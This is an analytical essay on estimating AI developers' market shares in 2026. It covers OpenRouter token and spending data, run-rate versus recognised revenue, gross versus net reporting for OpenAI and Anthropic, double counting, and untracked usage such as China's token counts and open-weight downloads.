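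The gap can be wider between individual models. 爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenRouter's report, puts the cost to customers per million tokens at about $0.02 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an open-weight model, and about $0.59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, the DeepSeek model came first with 77.8 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 9.8 trillion, about an eighth as many. At those prices, customers spent roughly $5.8 million on the Claude model, more than three times the roughly $1.6 million they spent on the DeepSeek model.

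### How much closed-weight spending grew

The same figures set a minimum for the growth in closed-weight spending. Total spending grew by a factor of 8.4, and closed-weight models accounted for about 74% of it at the end. If they had accounted for all of it in January, spending on them would have grown by a factor of 8.4 × 0.74, or about 6.2, and a lower starting share would mean faster growth.

A likelier starting share for closed-weight models is about 96% of spending, assuming that the price gap was already about tenfold in January and that they still had 69% of tokens. On those assumptions, their share of spending fell from 96% to 74% while spending on them grew about 6.5 times. Their value share fell far less than their volume share.

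Anthropic's share of programming spending on OpenRouter fell from 76% in January 2026 to 39% in November, 爱范儿 reported. Three Chinese developers of open-weight models (Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek) together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. Total programming spending had to almost double for Anthropic's programming sales on the platform to stay level. If it grew as fast as spending on the whole platform, those sales rose more than fourfold. The decline looks especially steep because January was a high point for Anthropic.

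Hosting companies take part of the money spent on open-weight models, so the 26% is an upper limit on what those models' developers receive. 爱范儿 counted 50 hosting companies selling DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on OpenRouter, at prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens.

### What drove the average price down

OpenRouter used a Shapley decomposition to divide the 84% fall among several causes that compound. If two changes each halve a price of $1, the first takes off 50 cents and the second only 25, so the amount credited to each depends on their order. The Shapley method averages over every possible order, which gives each change 37.5 cents.

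| Cause | Contribution, in percentage points | Part of the whole fall |
|---|---|---|
| More reuse of stored input | 33 | 39% |
| Shift to open-weight models | 28 | 33% |
| More input relative to output | 16 | 19% |
| New models launched at lower prices | 3 | 4% |
| Everything else | 4 | 5% |

The two press accounts of the breakdown use different units. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) presents the first four figures as percentages of the fall, while 爱范儿 describes the 3 as percentage points out of 84. The four figures add up to 80, which would leave a fifth of the fall unexplained if they are percentages, but only 4 of the 84 points if they are percentage points. 爱范儿's version is therefore more likely. The order of the causes is the same either way.

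The biggest cause is that agents reuse stored input. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. The provider can store this text in a cache and charge much less to read it again. OpenRouter found that, on average, a new input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. Cached tokens rose from 55% of agents' input at the end of 2025 to 91% in November 2026, according to 爱范儿.

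Tokens are also a less reliable unit of share because rereading is cheap, yet a token count gives a reread instruction the same weight as a newly written line of code. In November, accounts that behaved like agents were responsible for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter, 54% of the spending and only 21% of the requests. A model that suits long agent tasks can gain a lot of token share by rereading the same files.

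The second cause, the shift to open-weight models, lowers the average price by changing the mix of models people use, even if no developer cuts its prices. So a closed-weight developer that sees the market's average price fall by 84% can't assume it must cut its own price by the same amount.

On Ramp, Kharazian argues that price cuts explain recent declines in AI spending better than a move to lightweight models does. His evidence is that the share of companies' AI budgets going to expensive models rose from 25% after their first month of spending at least $100 to 64% by month 21. The OpenRouter and Ramp results may describe different customers. OpenRouter's users can change models very easily, while Ramp's data include many companies that buy subscriptions.

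Token use can also keep growing when spending does not. EconoTimes reported that paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 39% in the four weeks to mid-November from the previous four weeks, while spending was flat. OpenRouter's measure of how strongly usage responds to price fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At a value of 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. When spending is flat, a developer that loses value share also loses revenue, however fast its token count grows.

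### Matching the share to the revenue

A claim about a developer's revenue needs a value share, in the same market and period as the revenue.

OpenAI's $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covers subscriptions, advertising and API access, from both consumers and companies. A comparable market share would be that revenue divided by the world's spending on those products in the same quarter. ChatGPT's 53.7% isn't comparable because it is a share of visits to one kind of product in April. Menlo's 27% approximates a share of spending, but it covers only companies' model use in 2025.

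The measurement period matters because shares can change within weeks. 爱范儿 reported that Google's share among the four main closed-weight developers on OpenRouter rose from 19% to 34% in two weeks of November, after the release of Gemini 4 Neon. An analyst could reach very different conclusions depending on which figure they compared with Google's revenue for the whole quarter.

On OpenRouter, closed-weight models' share of spending probably fell from above 90% to nearly three quarters while customers' spending on them grew at least sixfold. Their share of tokens fell to 22%, but it would be wrong to pair that figure with revenue growth, because it measures tokens rather than spending.

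## Making developers' revenue figures comparable

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. A quarter of that is $17.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's $17.0 billion for July to September. But OpenAI's actual revenue in those months was about $10 billion. Of the $7.5 billion difference, about $5 billion is sales through partners that OpenAI doesn't book as its own revenue. The other $2.5 billion comes from projecting a strong September over a whole year.

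### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Unlike a run-rate, recognised revenue is what a company has booked for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic calculates its run-rate in two parts, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quoted:

run-rate = 13 × usage fees from the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription revenue

The formula multiplies usage fees by 13 because thirteen 28-day periods make almost a year. If a developer took $4 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $500 million a month in subscriptions, its run-rate would be $52 billion plus $6 billion, or $58 billion. OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. If that account is right, differences in their formulas explain little of the gap between the two companies' run-rates.

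Multiplying by 13 magnifies anything unusual in those four weeks. A customer that spends an extra $100 million on a one-off job adds $100 million to the year's revenue but $1.3 billion to the run-rate. Subscriptions distort the run-rate less, since most subscribers will still be paying next month. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, so its run-rate depends heavily on how much work customers sent in the latest 28 days. Mills's report uses the term "annual recurring revenue", which comes from subscription software and suggests a stability that usage fees don't have.

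Even without one-off sales, a fast-growing company's run-rate will be higher than its recognised revenue suggests, because the run-rate reflects the latest pace of sales while a quarter's revenue reflects the average pace over three months. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements, which put its run-rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion by April 6. The midpoint of those figures is $19.5 billion a year, or $4.9 billion a quarter, close to Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion. Dividing April's $30 billion by four gives $7.5 billion, which is nearly 60% too high.

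The same check reconciles OpenAI's figures. In a November interview, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an annualised run-rate of about $50 billion, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Mills had reported that the run-rate grew more than 70% from the start of the quarter. If it grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion. The midpoint is just under $40 billion a year, or almost $10 billion for the quarter.

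Recognised revenue is therefore the better basis for calculating market share. Where only run-rates are available, they should at least come from the same month. That isn't always possible. Rijo notes, for example, that Anthropic's amended filing leaves its October run-rate blank.

### Gross and net reporting

When a developer sells through a cloud company, gross reporting counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while net reporting counts only what the developer receives as revenue. Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross, and OpenAI reports its sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud net. The table traces a $100 sale through each route.

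| Sale | Customer pays | Cloud company keeps | Developer receives | Developer books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, through Amazon or Google | $100 | $16 | $84 | $100 |
| An OpenAI model, through Azure | $100 | $80 | $20 | $20 |

The Claude row uses the average cut in 2025. The Azure row uses the terms The Decoder described when OpenAI's run-rate was about $25 billion, and those terms may have changed since.

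The choice between gross and net reporting changes profit margins but not profit in dollars. Tully (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 at $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of 10%. If net reporting had lowered revenue by 8%, the same income would have been a margin of nearly 11%.

US accounting rules require a company to report revenue gross if it is the principal in a sale, meaning that it controls the product before the customer gets it. An agent arranges a sale for someone else and must report only its commission. A supermarket is the principal when it sells milk that it bought from a dairy, while a website that lists other people's holiday flats is usually an agent. Signs of control include being responsible for delivering the product, being free to set its price and bearing the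 risk of unsold stock.

Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 龙's account of its confidential prospectus. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales. Differences in contracts could justify both treatments, and the accounting rules allow some judgement. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

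OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, 龙 reports, citing Reuters. The difference probably does amount to billions, but it is a modest share of Anthropic's revenue. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would cut the company's reported revenue by about 6% to 10%. On Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, the cut would be $2.0 billion to $3.3 billion.

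The prospectus figures support that estimate. The size of the cut depends on two numbers:

reduction in revenue = part of revenue sold through clouds × part of each sale the cloud company keeps

In 2025, cloud sales made up 47% of revenue, and deducting about 16% of those sales reduces total revenue by roughly 8%. If cloud sales had since grown to 60% of revenue on the same terms, the reduction would be nearly 10%. On those terms it would be at most about 16%, even if every sale went through a cloud company.

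Converting OpenAI's revenue to the gross method raises it by 40%, while converting Anthropic's to the net method lowers it by at most about 10%, probably because Microsoft keeps far more of each sale than Anthropic's cloud partners do. OpenAI's September run-rate was about $50 billion as it books sales and about $70 billion by Anthropic's method, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI had given investors the higher number so that they could compare the two companies, and the first press reports didn't mention the adjustment. If Azure sales explain the whole $20 billion difference and OpenAI still gets 20% of them, customers were buying OpenAI's models through Azure at a rate of $25 billion a year, of which OpenAI booked $5 billion.

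Both companies' figures should be gross when estimating each developer's share of customer spending, and net when comparing what the developers receive. Even OpenAI's own figures aren't entirely net. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and states its revenue before deducting that payment.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up sellers' revenue can overstate a market's size even when every seller's accounts are correct. Suppose customers pay $100 million a year for a coding tool, and the tool's maker pays a model developer $60 million for tokens. Together, the two companies report $160 million of revenue. The developer's share of that total is 37.5%, but it received 60% of the $100 million customers spent.

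The remedy is to subtract what the sellers pay each other:

customer spending = sellers' combined revenue − payments between those sellers

An analyst can also avoid the problem by counting only one kind of revenue, such as sales of model access, and leaving out sales of products that other companies build with the models.

Double counting can distort trends as well as levels. Suppose the developer launches its own coding tool at the same price and wins all of the other company's customers. The developer's revenue rises from $60 million to $100 million, and the other company's falls to zero. Their combined revenue drops from $160 million to $100 million, so the market appears to shrink by more than a third, although customers are spending as much as before. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents that compete with tools built on their models, so some of this distortion is probably happening.

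Cloud sales create the same overlap. If Microsoft books the full $100 from an Azure sale and OpenAI books its $20 share, the two report $120. On a $100 sale of Claude through Amazon, Anthropic's $100 and Amazon's $16 commission add up to $116. Broad estimates of AI spending may have this problem too. Menlo's $37 billion estimate for 2025 overstates what customers spent if it counts both the applications sold to them and the tokens that application makers bought.

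Double counting should matter little when the total includes only OpenAI and Anthropic, which presumably buy very little from each other. It would matter if the total also included a coding startup.

### Revenue inside larger companies

Google develops frontier models, but its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish the revenue they bring in. Businesses pay for Gemini through Google Cloud, whose results also include storage, databases and rented computers. Consumers can get it in a subscription that also includes file storage. Google's models also write answers in its search engine, which earns money from advertising. An analyst could reasonably count all of a $20 subscription as AI revenue, or only the amount above what the customer would have paid for storage alone, but few outsiders have the data to estimate the second amount.

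Google Cloud's total revenue is a poor substitute for Gemini's revenue, partly because Google's rivals are also its customers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud, according to Rijo. As Anthropic uses the capacity it is paying for, Google Cloud's revenue will rise. An analyst who used cloud revenue to track Gemini would then count Anthropic's growth as Gemini's.

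Microsoft has a similar problem with the AI assistants in its office software, and so do Chinese companies such as Alibaba that develop models alongside much larger businesses. Analysts can estimate the missing revenue from surveys or usage, with the weaknesses already described, or leave these companies out and say so. They can also calculate how large the missing revenue would have to be to change the conclusion, which works well for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

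### OpenAI and Anthropic by quarter

Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. Its revenue was $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and $11,555 million in the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million. The interim figures are unaudited, and the company cautions on the filing's cover that the information may still change.

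OpenAI's figures are less certain because it hasn't published accounts. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second, citing a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources. Friar gave the $10 billion figure for the third quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the same amount. The reported growth rates, 18% and then nearly 50%, fit these amounts.

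The second quarter needs the most care, because Wheatley also wrote that Anthropic's revenue had jumped by "more than 50%" from the first quarter. The filed figures show growth of 144%, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports. An analyst who took the 50% literally would put Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $7.7 billion, $3 billion too high. OpenAI's part of the two-company total would then seem to have slipped from 42% to 37%. The actual fall was more than three times as large:

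| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | 54.6% |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 36.7% |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 37.1% |

Between the first and second quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, but its share of the two companies' combined revenue fell by 18 percentage points. Combined revenue grew by $7.8 billion, and OpenAI accounted for $1.0 billion, or 13%, of that growth. Over the past year, OpenAI's share fell from roughly 70% to 37%, and about half of that drop happened in this quarter.

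In the third quarter, OpenAI accounted for $3.3 billion of $8.7 billion in growth, or 38%. That was close to its existing share, so its share rose by only 0.4 points. This rise is too small to trust, because there would have been no rise if OpenAI's revenue was $9.8 billion and had been rounded up to $10 billion.

Business customers seem to have driven OpenAI's recovery. Friar said business revenue doubled from the second quarter and now makes up half of the total. If business revenue was half of the third quarter's $10 billion, it would have risen from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while consumer revenue would have risen from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Businesses would then account for about 75% of the growth.

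### The same quarters after correction

The next table shows OpenAI's share of the total under different accounting methods. The two middle columns reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% and 10% to approximate net reporting. The last column leaves Anthropic's revenue unchanged and raises OpenAI's by 40% to approximate gross reporting.

| 2026 | As reported | Anthropic reduced 6% | Anthropic reduced 10% | OpenAI raised 40% |
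|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 54.6% | 56.2% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Second quarter | 36.7% | 38.2% | 39.2% | 44.8% |
| Third quarter | 37.1% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 45.2% |

OpenAI's share falls by about 18 points in the second quarter in every column, partly because each column applies the same correction to all three quarters. Doing so may be wrong, since the proportion of sales made through cloud companies can change. But even if Anthropic's first-quarter revenue needed no correction and its second-quarter revenue needed the full 16%, OpenAI's share would still have dropped from 54.6% to 40.8%. To keep its share at 54.6% under gross reporting, OpenAI would have needed second-quarter sales of about $14 billion, twice what it booked.

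The small third-quarter rise in OpenAI's share depends on the reductions applied to Anthropic's revenue. If the right reductions were 10% in the second quarter and 6% in the third, OpenAI's share fell from 39.2% to 38.6%, but if they were 6% and then 10%, it rose from 38.2% to 39.6%. Under gross reporting, the rise could have been several percentage points, because OpenAI's business sales were growing quickly and many of them may have gone through Azure. The 40% adjustment is also less reliable for the earlier quarters because it is based on September alone.

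The size of OpenAI's share is much less certain than the fall in it. In the third quarter, OpenAI had 37% of the total as reported, and about 45% if both companies report gross. Its share would be about 34% if the cloud companies' cut were subtracted from Anthropic's revenue and the 20% that OpenAI pays Microsoft were subtracted from OpenAI's. However, many analysts would not subtract the Microsoft payment, because it isn't a sales commission in the usual sense.

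Quarterly totals may also hide a larger shift in share within the third quarter. Anthropic's run-rate was already about $65 billion in July, according to Mills, and its revenue for the whole quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. August and September must therefore have averaged only about $69 billion a year, so most of the quarter's 47% growth had happened by July. OpenAI, by contrast, grew from about $29 billion a year at the start of July to about $50 billion in September. On these figures, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from around a third in July to a little over 40% in September, even though its average share for the quarter was almost the same as in the previous quarter. This estimate is rough because it mixes run-rates with recognised revenue.

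### Two companies are not the market

These percentages are shares of two companies' combined revenue, so OpenAI's share of the full market must be lower than 37% if revenue is counted as reported.

OpenAI almost certainly lost share of that wider market in the second quarter too. If all the other developers together earned $5 billion in the first quarter, OpenAI had 36.9% of the market. Even if the others had then earned nothing in the second quarter, its share would have fallen to 36.7%, because Anthropic grew so much. OpenAI could have gained share only if the others earned more than $5 billion in the first quarter and their revenue then shrank, or if they were several times the size of OpenAI and Anthropic combined and growing slowly.

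OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, but whether its share of the whole market rose or fell depends on sellers whose revenue nobody publishes. If those sellers' combined revenue went from $5 billion in the second quarter to $7 billion in the third, OpenAI's share rose from 28.8% to 29.4%. If their revenue reached $8 billion, OpenAI's share fell to 28.6%.

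## Allowing for usage that nobody counts

Much AI use involves no sale, or a sale that the usual datasets miss. OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026. Google's products and APIs processed more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026 alone, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026).

Counting untracked usage makes the market bigger and a developer's share smaller, but it doesn't change the developer's recorded revenue. An analyst can therefore know a developer's revenue exactly and still be wrong about whether its share rose or fell.

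### What the datasets miss

| Kind of use | Who could know the amount | Available proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on company or personal machines | Whoever runs them | Downloads, or use of the same models on hosting services |
| Developers' own internal use | The developer | Remarks by executives, or the part of its code that AI writes |
| AI built into search and office software | The product's owner | Its total tokens minus its API tokens |
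| Direct contracts that bypass marketplaces | The developer, the cloud company and the customer | Developers' revenue and API token counts |
| Use inside China | Chinese providers and the government | Official totals and companies' announcements |

Use on private machines is the hardest to estimate. Once a company has copied a model's weights, the developer has no routine way to see how much the company uses them. Chip purchases are a weak guide, because the same chips can do other work.

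Internal use can be heavy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's top user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). At $0.47 per million, the rough average for closed-weight tokens on OpenRouter, that would cost $47,000 a month, but OpenAI earns nothing from it. Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), which suggests heavy use, though the amount isn't given. There is a good case for leaving internal use out of market share, since rivals have little chance of winning it.

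Google's figures allow a rough estimate of the usage of AI built into other products. Its APIs were processing about 19 billion tokens a minute in May, or 0.8 quadrillion a month. If the 3.2 quadrillion total includes those tokens, about three quarters of it passed through Google's own products. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026), but that doesn't show how many tokens the summaries use.

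Direct contracts also account for a lot of usage. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. Together they used at least about 500 trillion tokens, a sixth of OpenRouter's count for its latest year. Unlike the other kinds of untracked usage, these contracts bring in revenue that appears in the seller's accounts. An analyst who works from marketplace data has to add them to both the seller's sales and the market.

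### China's token counts

Cheng and Hu (2026) reported in *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* that, according to official figures, China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025. At the March rate, China uses as many tokens in 22 days as OpenRouter handles in a year.

It isn't clear what the official count includes. Doubao, the model family from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, passed 120 trillion tokens a day in the same month, according to CGTN (2026). If both counts covered the same use, Doubao would have had 86% of the country's tokens, leaving 20 trillion a day for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. But the research firm IDC put the ByteDance cloud business's share of tokens on Chinese clouds at only 49.2% in the first half of 2025, according to KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens*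 (2025). ByteDance may have gained share since then, but the counts probably also differ in scope. Doubao's may include use in ByteDance's own apps or outside China.

The official figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the year's total. Daily use rose from about 1 trillion tokens to 100 trillion. Steady exponential growth would have produced only about 8 quadrillion tokens over the year, and linear growth about 18 quadrillion. To reach 21.1 quadrillion, most of the growth would have had to come early in the year, but ByteDance's own count, still only 30 trillion a day in September, suggests it didn't. The annual total may therefore cover more kinds of use than the daily figures do.

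Estimates of the world total are also unreliable. Altman put average use at about 100,000 tokens per person a month, according to The American Bazaar (2026), which comes to 0.8 quadrillion for 8 billion people. Google and China alone add up to more than 7 quadrillion a month, or roughly 900,000 per person. That is about nine times Altman's figure, so either he was counting something narrower or his estimate was too low.

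### How untracked usage reverses a trend

Suppose a dataset covers $100 million of sales in year 1 and $200 million in year 2, and one developer's sales rise from $40 million to $90 million. Its measured share rises from 40% to 45%. Now suppose customers also ran rivals' open-weight models on their own machines, and this use was worth $20 million in year 1 and $150 million in year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
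|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $40 million | $90 million |
| Tracked market | $100 million | $200 million |
| Untracked usage | $20 million | $150 million |
| Whole market | $120 million | $350 million |
| Measured share | 40% | 45% |
| Share of the whole market | 33% | 26% |

The developer's revenue more than doubled. Its share of the measured market rose by five percentage points, but its share of the whole market, including usage that nobody counts, fell by almost eight.

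The two shares differ because of the dataset's coverage, meaning the tracked market divided by the whole market. If all the untracked usage belongs to others:

share of the whole market = measured share × coverage

Coverage fell from 83% to 57%, which more than cancelled the rise in measured share. In general, a measured gain is really a loss if:

new coverage ÷ old coverage < old measured share ÷ new measured share

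In the example, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 0.89. If coverage had stayed at 83%, the developer's share would have risen from 33% to 37.5%. A dataset that omits a lot of usage can still show the correct direction of a trend, as long as it omits the same proportion each year.

An analyst who can't estimate the untracked usage can still work out how much would change the conclusion. The developer's $90 million in revenue is a third of a $270 million market, so its share fell only if untracked usage in year 2 was worth more than $70 million. Judging whether usage passed a threshold is often easier than estimating the exact amount.

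### Reporting a range

An analyst should report a low and a high estimate instead of one number, to show the uncertainty. Suppose that, based on the available proxies, untracked usage in the same example is $10 million to $30 million in year 1 and $50 million to $150 million in year 2.

| | Share if untracked usage was low | Share if untracked usage was high |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 36.4% | 30.8% |
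| Year 2 | 36.0% | 25.7% |

The ranges overlap, so the developer's share could have risen from 30.8% to 36.0% or fallen from 36.4% to 25.7%. But the rise requires the high estimate of uncounted usage to be right in year 1 and the low one in year 2. If the same method produced both years' estimates, it was probably wrong in the same direction both times. In that case the share fell whether both high estimates or both low estimates were right, though by only 0.4 points with the low ones. An analyst who concludes that the share fell should state that this assumes the errors ran in the same direction.

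OpenAI's loss of share in the second quarter of 2026 was so large that adding untracked usage, like adding other developers' unpublished revenue, almost certainly wouldn't reverse it. OpenAI's 0.4-point gain on Anthropic in the third quarter is much less certain. If untracked usage was worth $1 billion in the second quarter, growth to $1.8 billion in the third would be enough to erase that gain.

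### Putting a value on unpaid use

To add unpaid use to a market in dollars, an analyst has to give it a price. There are three common choices.

Private use of a free model should count as zero if the question is who receives customers' money, since it isn't part of any developer's sales. But a developer's share can then look stable while more and more work moves to free models used privately.

**The cost of running the model** suits questions about how much companies spend on AI in total. It covers hardware, electricity and staff:

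cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour

Suppose a set of machines costs $20 an hour and can process 200 million tokens an hour. At full capacity, a million tokens cost $0.10. If the machines sit idle nine tenths of the time, each million costs $1.00. Two companies running the same model can therefore have very different costs per token, and outsiders rarely know how busy their machines are.

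**The price of an equivalent paid service** suits questions about the dollar value of the work each developer's models do. But "equivalent" can mean the same open-weight model from a hosting company or a closed-weight model that does the same job, and the closed-weight model may cost ten times as much. Even one model can have several prices. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, priced about 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at 7,355 yuan using the official price and 4,577 yuan, or 38% less, when software chose among hosting companies.

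Valuing uncounted tokens at the paid price also tends to overstate the sales that developers missed. A company that processes 10 trillion tokens on its own machines would pay $4.7 million for them at $0.47 per million. But it might have bought only 2 trillion at that price, for $940,000, and left the rest of the work undone.

Whether share rose or fell can depend on the choice of price. The next table uses the reversal example again, with the $20 million and $150 million as values at the paid price and the cost of running the models assumed to be a fifth of that price.

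| Value of unpaid use | Year 1 | Year 2 | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | $0 | Rises from 40% to 45% |
| Running cost | $4 million | $30 million | Rises from 38.5% to 39.1% |
| Paid price | $20 million | $150 million | Falls from 33.3% to 25.7% |

The break-even value is about 24% of the paid price. Below that, the developer gained share, and above it the developer lost share.

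China's official count of 140 trillion tokens a day gives a sense of the real amounts. At that rate, the country would process about 12.9 quadrillion tokens in a quarter. The next table values those tokens at the rough OpenRouter prices for open-weight and closed-weight tokens, then adds the result to OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

| Price per million tokens | Value of China's tokens | OpenAI's part of the total |
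|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | 37.1% |
| $0.05 (open-weight) | $0.6 billion | 36.2% |
| $0.47 (closed-weight) | $6.1 billion | 30.3% |

The open-weight price is the more realistic of the two. ByteDance originally aimed to earn just over 10 billion yuan ($1.45 billion) in 2026 from selling access to models, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). OpenAI earned that much about every two weeks in the third quarter. At 120 trillion tokens a day for a year, the target works out to about 3 cents per million tokens. ByteDance has since raised the target, and many of the tokens probably served its own free apps, so customers likely paid more than that. Still, including China would change a developer's volume share greatly and its value share very little.

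### Downloads as a proxy

Downloads are the most obvious measure of the use of open-weight models that people run themselves. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

Developers rank very differently by downloads than by use. The token counts below come from *State of AI*, OpenRouter's study with a16z, and cover November 2024 to November 2025. The download totals run to March 2026 for Alibaba and Meta and to January 2026 for DeepSeek and Mistral.

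| Developer | Downloads | Tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million | 5.6 trillion |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 million | 4.0 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 128 million | 14.4 trillion |
| Mistral | 124 million | 2.9 trillion |

Qwen had about seven times as many downloads as DeepSeek but well under half as many tokens on OpenRouter. Using downloads to divide OpenRouter's traffic between them would therefore overstate Qwen relative to DeepSeek by a factor of about 19. New models can also gain heavy use before they have many downloads. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, handled 27% of the open-weight tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data by January, without a matching number of downloads.

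Model size explains part of the difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, and Qwen has many models of that size. Small models are cheap to run, and programmers often load them in automated tests. Each request for a model's files counts as a download, so a test that runs every night can add hundreds a year without doing any useful work. A company that downloads DeepSeek's largest model once and serves it to 50,000 employees may add only one.

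Download totals also depend on who counts them. Pichai said in July that Google's open-weight Gemma models had more than 900 million downloads, about 300 million of them for Gemma 4, released in April. That leaves about 600 million for older versions. But Lambert and Brand's March total includes only 247 million downloads for all American models other than Llama. The later date of Google's figure may explain some of the gap, and Google may also count downloads from other sites.

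Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these limits but argue that downloads correlate strongly with other usage data and show the same trends. That holds for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones by both measures, but it doesn't hold well for individual developers, which is the level that matters for market share.

Downloads could still be a good guide to private use despite the mismatch, because OpenRouter doesn't record private use either. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to *State of AI*, pointing out that many small models run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, outside any managed service. Qwen may lead on private machines while DeepSeek leads on hosting services. But a small model on a laptop usually does little work compared with a large one in a data centre, so even widespread private use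 of small models may be worth little money.

### Hosting services as a proxy

Another approach is to assume that companies use open-weight models privately much as they do through hosting services. Li and colleagues studied such services in the last quarter of 2025, using records from AI Ping, a Chinese platform that measures hosting companies and sends customers' requests to them.

Of the 16 model families in their published comparison, the most used handled 32% of requests and the top five handled 87%. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ranked first, and DeepSeek also ranked first on OpenRouter. Customers kept using older models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, after newer ones came out, so an estimate that assumes everyone switches to the latest version would be wrong.

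The number of companies offering a model was a poor guide to how much it was used. A fair number of hosts offered Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but it received little traffic. Hosts may list a model because they expect demand that never arrives.

These data can help an analyst estimate which open-weight models people use, but not how much they use them. Li and colleagues published relative rather than actual volumes to protect customers, and they describe their data as a sample, not a measure of global market share. About 89% of requests came from inside China, although the location may reflect where a request entered the network rather than where the user was. Several of the authors work for the company that runs AI Ping, so they have an interest in the finding that its routing saves money, though this matters less for the ranking of models.

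The ranking counts requests, which can differ greatly in size. On OpenRouter, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens in October 2026, compared with about 3,500 for one from a human user. A model that handles a tenth of the requests could handle most of the tokens if its requests come mainly from agents.

### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter's report for 2026 says that the platform "isn't the whole market", though many people treat its data as a measure of the whole market. OpenRouter lists Reuters, the Brookings Institution and Cisco among those that have used the data. *State of AI* is less cautious than the 2026 report. It calls the platform's traffic representative because of its scale and diversity, with more than half of usage coming from outside the United States, but concedes that the data miss some usage patterns elsewhere.

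Even a large sample of OpenRouter use can be biased, because the customers most loyal to closed-weight developers are probably the most likely to be missing. The investor Tunguz describes OpenRouter as close to the frontier of API use, where software developers compare prices and performance daily. A bank with a three-year contract for one developer's model has little reason to use OpenRouter. The 2025 study also left out customers who used OpenRouter with their own accounts at a developer, according to the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI.

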